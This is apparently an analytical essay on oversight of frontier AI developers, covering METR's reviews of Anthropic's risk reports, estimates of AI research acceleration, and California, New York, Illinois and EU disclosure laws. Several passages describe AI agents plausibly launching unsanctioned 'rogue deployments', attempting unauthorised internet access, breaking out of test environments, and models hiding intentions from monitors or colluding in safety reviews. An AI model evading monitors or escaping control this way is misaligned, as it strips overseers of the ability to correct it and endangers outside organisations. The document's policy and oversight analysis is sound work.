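Anthropic had relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff, and reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But five had at first given a more worrying answer. Three thought it likely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them, however, never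 directly answered the question again. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR found that the company had counted the missing answer as a no, so the accurate result was 15 out of 16.

One answer would not have changed the rating, but the survey had bigger problems. The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% had to choose the same option. The survey's title and opening line made clear that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so any changes could only be toward less risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

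METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. It argued that progress might speed up enormously without full automation if AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction.

METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests showed the limits of Opus 4.6, and because after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of science.

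Does it matter, if the rating was right anyway? It does for anyone who plans to rely on the next one. An invented example shows how little a survey like this can add. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that a model is dangerous. The survey clears a safe model nine times out of ten, but it also clears a dangerous one six times out of ten, because the lowest option is so broad. After a reassuring result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

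$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 7\%$$

The survey lowered the estimate from 10% to 7%, so a rating of "very low" would need much more support from other evidence. Here that evidence came from what happened after the release, so it could not have justified the decision to release. It would also be missing for a model that a company doesn't release, such as Anthropic's Model 2, because the public can't report on a model it has never used. Readers of a risk report need to know that the method would have given a different answer if the model had been dangerous, and a correct rating doesn't show that.

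Anthropic deserves some credit here, since it held a veto over this review and let METR publish it.

### Four companies at once

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared private information about how staff used and monitored AI.

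METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to build one that could survive serious attempts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months.

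Anthropic had rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible" in February. That is compatible with METR's finding, because a small rogue deployment that staff quickly shut down would cause little harm. But METR's finding is easier to use, because readers learn what the agents could probably do, what they could not, and which of these METR expected to change first.

The report also tested what four competitors would accept. Before approving the use of its private information, any of them could have withdrawn without the public hearing about it. Companies could redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell whose agents were the most worrying.

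### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

METR got its deepest access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Starting in mid-August, its team spent about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's training data, staffing figures, internal surveys and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

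METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz quotes the main findings at length on thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

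The threshold in Anthropic's policy is a factor of two. In August, the company judged that it had not reached this threshold and rated the risk from automated research as "low". METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

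Anthropic's private estimate was closer to METR's than the public could tell. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

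A speed-up of 1.97 is below the threshold of two, but nobody can measure a speed-up precisely enough for the difference to mean anything. The 95% confidence interval for METR's benchmark estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It would have been better for Anthropic to say that the speed-up was about two and might be on either side of the threshold than to say "not yet", and doing so wouldn't have revealed any secrets.

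Once its models pass the threshold, Anthropic has to commission an outside review of any heavily redacted report, so its own judgement about the threshold decides whether anyone else must review that judgement. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic also plans to have made its models harder to steal and its monitoring more complete by the time they pass the threshold. In his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that if a lab's model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he would expect the lab to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic's private doubts don't prove that this happened, but they show how easily it could.

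### The checks inside Anthropic

Anthropic has three other checks that don't depend on METR. The first is the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to order an outside review. This is potentially the strongest, because the trust could order a review that the company doesn't want. There is no public sign that the trust has ever used this power, and Anthropic itself began the process that led to METR's November assessment.

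The second check is that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. They know far more about Anthropic than an outsider could learn in 11 weeks, but they can object only to mistakes they know about. Staff who believed the biological filters were running could not have corrected a report that said so. Many employees presumably also own shares, which gives them a reason to want a favorable report.

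The third is the review that Anthropic had Claude write of the August misalignment assessment. Claude's doubts about the alignment tests and its account of the disagreement among senior staff are useful, and readers can weigh them without trusting Claude.

Anthropic trained Claude and assigned it to review whether models like itself are safe, so Claude's approval is much weaker evidence than its criticism. If Claude models could hide misaligned goals, a reassuring review by Claude could itself be deceptive. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people verifying the results, to reduce the risk that one system colludes or misses something. A rival company's model would still make mistakes, but its review would involve less of a conflict of interest.

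### How independent is METR?

METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its reviews, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have also provided access to their models and free tokens, the units in which companies charge for AI use. METR uses these for its own research as well as for evaluations. It can't do much of this work without access to frontier models, so a company can have some influence over METR without paying it.

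The company also chooses the reviewer. Anthropic's policy gives the trust a say in the choice only when an outside review is mandatory, which has not happened yet. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, and there is no sign that the company picked it for being lenient, but Anthropic could invite a more lenient reviewer next time.

The terms of publication have changed with almost every project:

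| METR publication | What the companies could do beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Check it for confidential information | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 | Redact it or veto it | METR reworded one minor point |
| Review on automated research, May 2026 | Redact it or veto it | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact their own information or withdraw silently, but not veto the report | Companies removed some supporting details |
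| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Companies now have less formal control over what METR publishes, since they had no veto over the Frontier Risk Report and METR can now disclose whether its findings depend on redacted material. But the amount of missing evidence has grown along with METR's access. In the pilot, METR thought the redactions were small and justified, and that the public would gain little from the missing passages. In November it submitted a report of about 100 pages, but readers could not see most of the evidence that had persuaded METR. The missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down, so outsiders cannot check why METR found no significant ones.

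Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap. He also wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

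The roadmap argument is serious, because if faster AI research is dangerous, so is a detailed account of how to speed it up. But the same argument would justify hiding almost anything about the threat, and it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest. Someone outside the company could decide which details are too dangerous to release, or at least read the full version. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full version.

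Some of the pressure on reviewers doesn't show up as redactions. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR was unusually frank that it depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected its judgement calls. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and it was selective about which redactions it challenged. METR stands by its conclusions, but its criticisms are probably best read as a minimum.

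### Assessors inside the company

Most outside tests still involve sending prompts to a model over the internet, which reveals little about how a company monitors its own agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Williams and Freund, who both worked on the paper, also wrote the GovAI analysis of Anthropic's policy.

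METR has twice tried to check what a developer reports. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

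Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously and to cover monitoring, the permissions that companies give their agents, and alignment. They also want companies to be required to tell the evaluator why they refuse a request for information. They set out four options for publishing the findings: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report.

METR's May review shows how much it matters whether readers get the full review, a summary, or only a statement that a review took place. A statement that METR had reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research would have been true and probably reassuring, but it would have omitted the verdict that the evidence was inadequate. The summary contains the verdict and the miscounted answer. Only the full review explains that the lowest option on the survey went up to 50%, which readers need to know to judge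 whether METR was fair.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company would see each report first and could redact sensitive information under a narrow rule, but could not remove findings for being unfavourable. It would then publish a response explaining which recommendations it planned to adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's trust, and eventually to a government agency if nobody else acted.

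The word "narrow" is likely to be the weak point. Anthropic could argue that its November redactions already met such a rule, since it described them as removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Permanent assessors might also grow closer to the people they assess. The paper suggests cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets, but these could also discourage assessors from treating the company as a future employer.

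Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic is "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, and Sam Altman has promised them employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. Companies can easily withdraw such promises. The law requires inspectors at American nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses, and some bills now before Congress would also require government evaluators inside AI companies.

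## What must developers disclose by law?

Since January 2026, California has required the biggest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report some of those risks privately to the state. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois is phasing in its own. The European Union asks for more detail than any of these states, but the public sees little of it. No general federal law in the US requires a company to tell anyone that its model has behaved dangerously.

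### Who has to comply in California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, relies on disclosure. A year earlier he had vetoed a tougher bill. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), that bill would have imposed outside audits, a "kill switch" and clearer legal liability on the largest developers.

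The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If a developer had 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, reaching that total would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{4} \times 10^{15}} = 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 116 \text{ days}$$

Later training also counts toward the threshold, so a developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would exceed it. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and the legislature acknowledged that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

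The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers only have to publish a short fact sheet with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that ignored the law would not face a fine under it. The same is true of the laws in New York and Illinois.

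SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

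California's threshold for a catastrophe is much lower than those the companies tend to set for themselves. An attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but would fall far short of Anthropic's COVID-sized threshold for novel weapons.

### What a large developer must publish

The first document is a framework that must cover ten topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law lets the company decide how to address each topic and doesn't set a maximum level of risk or require any particular test.

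The company must follow whatever it writes, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. A company can break the law by continuing if it wrote "we will pause," but almost can't if it wrote "we may consider pausing." Stelling and colleagues found plenty of this vaguer wording before the law took effect.

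Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones, as OpenAI does with its two frameworks. The penalties presumably apply to the document a company publishes to comply with the law, so it matters which document contains a promise. A company that materially changes the legally required document has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

The second document is a transparency report, due by the time the company releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and the other steps the company took under its framework. A system card can meet this requirement. The law requires only summaries, so the company doesn't have to publish the evidence.

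SB 53 requires a public report only when a company makes a model available to third parties, and access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A model that only staff use, such as Anthropic's Model 2, therefore doesn't need one, however capable it is.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the original for five years, but they don't have to send it to the state.

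SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. For example, a company might report that its biological filters cover all its traffic, then find that they missed a group of contractors for months. If nobody knew about the gap, the company could easily show good faith. It would be harder to show that the claim was reasonable without measuring the coverage, and that would probably depend on what checks the company had run.

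### What only the state sees

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The company can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. Officials must restrict access to staff who need to know, and the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request.

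The law doesn't specify what a summary should contain. A developer might well comply by writing "We assessed the risk from internal use this quarter and judged it to be low," but an official could do almost nothing with that.

A better summary would tell the state what the models can do, what they have access to and who is watching them. METR's three questions about rogue deployments, on means, motive and opportunity, would be a sensible way to organise it. Charnock and colleagues want assessors inside companies to examine monitoring, agents' permissions and alignment, and a summary could cover the same subjects. Here is an invented example:

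| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | One unreleased model, in use by staff since 3 March |
| Scale | 40,000 agent sessions a day, a third of them working on training code |
| Permissions | Agents can change training code but can't copy model weights |
| Monitoring | Covers 85% of sessions, up from 70% last quarter |
| Incidents | Four unauthorised attempts to reach the internet; monitors caught three within an hour, and an engineer noticed the fourth after nine days |
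| Rating | Low, with moderate confidence |
| Reassess if | Monitoring falls below 80%, or another incident lasts more than a day |
| Responsible | Head of internal security |

An official reading this would know to ask about the fourth incident. They could also work out that if the monitors catch 90% of bad behaviour in the sessions they cover, they catch only about 77% overall:

$$0.85 \times 0.90 \approx 0.77$$

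The true figure would be lower if agents misbehaved more often where nobody was watching. None of this helps a thief much, especially in a confidential document.

The state also receives reports of "critical safety incidents", which a developer must file within 15 days of discovering one. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

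- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

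Under the first category, the company in SEC-014, the invented weight-theft entry, would have to report the theft only if somebody was hurt, and by then a report would be much less useful. The law's whistleblower chapter uses a broader definition, under which loss of property is enough.

A breach like the one at Hugging Face in July would probably also fall outside the first three categories if it injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion. It would have to qualify under the fourth, and the developer would be the first to judge whether the model was deceiving it and whether catastrophic risk had materially risen. CalMatters reported that advocates of tighter regulation want a lower threshold so that the law covers such hackings.

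Staff who work on these risks can also report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law privately to the attorney general, and developers may not stop them or retaliate. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The public learns a little of this indirectly. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general on what employees disclosed. Both must anonymise and combine the information, which will be difficult with so few large developers. If only two companies reported incidents in a year, officials would have to omit nearly all the interesting details to hide which company reported which incident.

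### New York and Illinois

On 27 March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act's definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and large developer match California's almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

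The differences mostly favour the regulator. A company must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Its framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, whereas California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The state must approve any departure from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, and it can share the summaries with other government bodies. California's law has a provision for sharing incident reports and employee disclosures, but not these summaries.

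New York will also have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules. Large developers must fund the office, and they can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns them and whom officials should contact.

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It was the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the whistleblower protections and the statement to the state apply from January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements apply from January 2028.

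The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates Pritzker's signature, bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bars the developer from tying payment to the audit's result. Auditors may read unredacted documents, but the developer can make them do so on its premises and ban them from taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

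The auditor must assess whether the company has chosen senior people to carry out its commitments and given them enough power to do so. This is close to asking whether risks have owners, which developers' published documents omit more often than any other field. But the auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

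The table shows who gets to read what. It includes the EU's rules, under which developers send reports to the European Commission's AI Office.

| Law | What the public sees | What only a regulator sees | What stays with the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Framework; report on each released model; anonymised yearly reports from 2027 | Internal-use summaries; incident reports; employees' disclosures | Unredacted documents; the evidence behind the summaries |
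| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same, with a more detailed framework; yearly state report from 2028 | Internal-use summaries; incident reports | Unredacted documents; the evidence |
| Illinois, in stages from January 2027 | Much the same, plus a redacted yearly audit; yearly state report by 2029 | Internal-use summaries; incident reports; employees' disclosures | Unredacted documents, which the auditor can read |
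| EU code of practice | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce risk | Full framework; full report on each model; serious incident reports | Whatever the AI Office doesn't request |

### What Europe asks for

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Independent experts drafted a code of practice to show how developers can meet those duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the duties. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused.

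A signatory sends the AI Office a report on each such model by the time it goes on sale in the EU. The report has to explain in detail why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, how much safety margin is left, and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. The conditions are the most valuable part, because the company has to name in advance what would change its mind. Anthropic's February summary included no such conditions, and no American state requires them.

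European regulators should therefore receive something closer to a safety case than California's do. The company still decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the AI Office can question its reasoning. Since August 2026, the office can also evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers.

The code is also stricter about reporting incidents. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, and two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The company in SEC-014 would have to tell EU regulators within a week but might never have to tell California's, even if it were based in California.

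| | California | New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Theft of weights that injures nobody | Generally not reportable | Generally not reportable | Reportable |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

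A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely counts as large and 0.005% for one with $20 billion in revenue. The European maximum for the second company would be $600 million. California's attorney general could allege several violations at once, and a lawsuit would embarrass a company in ways that a fine doesn't, but the state can't rely on the size of the penalty to deter violations.

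The main weakness of Europe's rules is that it is unclear how far they cover research. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. If that exclusion is decisive, a company could run a dangerous experiment on an unreleased model without having to report it. But the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the duties on systemic risk explicitly include risks from a model's development as well as its use. If a model escapes from a laboratory test and attacks a real website, lawyers can reasonably argue either way about whether the exclusion applies, because the company intended a laboratory test but the attack affected someone outside the laboratory.

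The Commission may soon have to take a position on whether the research exemption covers model testing. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the exemption covered such testing. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

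### How to make California's law work

On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. The guide starts from the dilemma that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but people may get hurt if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that would let lawmakers choose better rules later. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government verifies their claims.

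Singer and colleagues mainly want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models next, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that take over the work of AI research. They also think early decisions will shape the law for years. Officials must decide which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and which incident reports deserve attention first.

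The level of detail may matter most of these. If officials accept a framework full of phrases like "as appropriate", all companies will learn they can write one, and the ban on breaking their own frameworks will prohibit little.

SB 53 is much stronger on disclosure than on verification. It gives no agency the power to inspect a developer, test its models or demand the evidence behind a summary. The state can sue over a false statement, but it must first suspect that the statement is false, so it depends on employees who come forward, journalists, outside researchers and the companies' own corrections.

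Three people who worked on Carnegie's guide have since joined organizations affected by SB 53. One member of its writing group now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another at Anthropic, which has to file them. An adviser is now at OpenAI. This isn't very surprising, because people who understand frontier AI policy are scarce, but it is relevant when judging the guide's description of SB 53 as a "critical first step".

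### What California may add

Newsom now wants some of the measures he vetoed in 2024. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations, he ordered state agencies to recommend changes. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and he released it two days later.

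Most of the attention went to a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The proposals on disclosure would change more of a company's ordinary work. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and would have to report more kinds of incident.
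- They would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.
- The state would license auditors, and might assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose.

Licensed auditors would also give regulators their unredacted findings, which would close the biggest gap in the current law, that the state cannot see what a company has redacted. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that testing would continue through training, development and deployment, so the rules would cover models that a company never releases. Covering contractors also makes sense, because the long gap in Anthropic's biological filters was in contractors' traffic.

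Disclosing the computing power used for automated research is a clever proposal because the number is easier to check than a claim about how much faster research has become. METR spent 11 weeks estimating how much Anthropic's research had sped up, and its estimate still had a wide margin of error. A company should already know what its chips are used for. But the figure wouldn't show how productive that work was, and companies could argue at length about which jobs count as automated research.

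None of this is law yet, and the legislature does not return until 7 December. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is optimistic in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. He notes that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through, and that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. He considers a court challenge a bigger threat than Congress overriding the state.

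### The federal gap

In September 2026 CNA found no broad federal duty for American companies to disclose that a model has deceived people, evaded restrictions or broken into other systems, unless the behaviour has already caused concrete harm. Other laws cover some of the consequences. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state has rules on leaks of personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents its safeguards.

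These laws protect investors and customers, so they may not require disclosure of a danger to everyone else. Suppose a company finds in a private test that its new model can hide its intentions from monitors. No data has leaked, no customer has lost money, and the share price hasn't moved. Federal law probably doesn't require the company to tell anyone, and California's incident rules don't either if the test was designed to provoke the behaviour. The result might appear in a quarterly internal-use summary if the company counted it as part of an assessment and chose to mention it.

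Several proposals in Congress aim to close the gap. CNA described a bill that would make companies report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. By 4 December there were three broader proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

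Three federal proposals differ in how much they would let the government see. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to make their case to officials and get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

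Passing any of them over the president's objection would be hard. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have 56 seats in the next Senate and at least 250 in the House. If every Democrat voted in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reporting may be one of the few measures that could attract that much Republican support, though he is less sure of it than of tougher export controls.

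## Does compulsory disclosure change what firms report?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a firm may reveal even bad news without any law, because readers will assume something worse if it stays silent. It is therefore not obvious that AI developers would disclose too little if they were free to choose, as lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels have all assumed.

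### Why a firm might disclose without a law

Suppose three AI developers each know their own chance of causing a catastrophe. It is 1% for Developer A, 3% for B and 8% for C. They can't lie, publishing costs nothing, and each wants readers to think its risk is as low as possible. Readers assume that a silent developer has the average risk of all the silent ones.

If all three say nothing, readers put each of them at

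$$\frac{1+3+8}{3} = 4\%$$

Suppose developers A, B and C have risks of 1%, 3% and 8%, and readers know the three figures but not which developer each belongs to. If no one publishes, readers assume each developer's risk is the average, 4%. That is four times A's true risk, so A publishes its figure. Readers then put B and C at the average of 3% and 8%, which is 5.5%. That is worse than B's true figure, so B publishes too, and readers can work out that C's risk is 8%. Economists call this process unravelling. A law requiring disclosure would add nothing here, because readers can already work out all three figures.

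The argument depends on conditions that AI developers don't meet. Readers must be able to trust the figures, but outsiders can't check whether a developer's risk is 1% or 8%, and the companies mostly publish words such as "low" instead of figures. Readers must also know that a silent firm has something to hide. In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed that firms can withhold bad news if readers can't tell them apart from firms that have no news. A developer that never ran a test has no result to disclose, and outsiders may not be able to tell it apart from one that is hiding a bad result.

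### What happens when disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia, another accounting researcher, showed in 1983 that the process can stop partway if publishing also harms the firm. Suppose publishing hurts a developer as much as a 2.8-percentage-point rise in readers' estimate of its risk. A still gains from publishing, because it lowers readers' estimate by 3 points, from 4% to 1%. B would lower the estimate by only 2.5 points, from 5.5% to 3%, so it stays silent.

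| Cost of publishing | A (1%) | B (3%) | C (8%) | What readers assume about a silent developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Publishes | Publishes | Gains nothing by hiding | 8% |
| 2.8 points | Publishes | Silent | Silent | 5.5% |
| 4 points | Silent | Silent | Silent | 4% |

In the middle row, readers treat B and C alike although C is nearly three times as dangerous. A law that made everyone publish would let readers tell them apart, but it would leave B slightly worse off, since B would give up 2.8 points to gain 2.5. So a company with a fairly good record may have reason to oppose such a law.

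The outcome also depends on what readers expect. If they expected a report from every developer except the worst, they would take B's silence to mean 8%, and B would gain 5 points by publishing. Voluntary promises like the ones companies made in Seoul in 2024 may help by making silence look suspicious before any law requires a report.

Publishing has large drawbacks for an AI developer, for the same reasons that most companies keep their risk registers private. The theory therefore predicts that the most careful companies will publish something, the others will hold back, and a law will affect those others more. The United States ran something close to a test of this prediction in 2005, though with ordinary listed companies.

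### The rule of 2005

In December 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring most listed American companies to include a section on their main risk factors in their annual reports, and to update it each quarter if the risks changed materially. The rule did not list which risks to cover.

Many firms were already describing their risks because the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave them a reason to. The law protects a company from being sued over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company published "meaningful cautionary statements" alongside the forecast. Congress wrote that boilerplate would not qualify, and courts later refused protection to firms whose warnings stayed the same while their risks changed.

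That protection matters mainly to firms that expect lawsuits, so Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick*, followed two groups of firms from 1996 to 2010, one at high risk of being sued and one at low risk. They estimated each firm's chance of facing a shareholder class action from its size, share price movements, trading volume and industry. They picked 181 firms at random from those that had ranked in the riskiest tenth in at least one year before the rule, and 112 from those whose estimated chance had stayed low. The average chance was about 13% a year in the riskiest tenth and never above about 1.5% in the low group.

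| | Firms likely to be sued | Firms unlikely to be sued |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length before the rule | 265 words in 1996, rising steadily | Never above 600 words |
| Typical length after the rule | 6,602 words by 2010 | A sharp jump in 2005, but usually less than half the other group's length |
| Length compared with the executives' discussion of results | About 50% from 2000 | About 10% until 2005, then much the same as the other group |
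| Typical similarity to the previous year's text | 0.61 | 0.77 |

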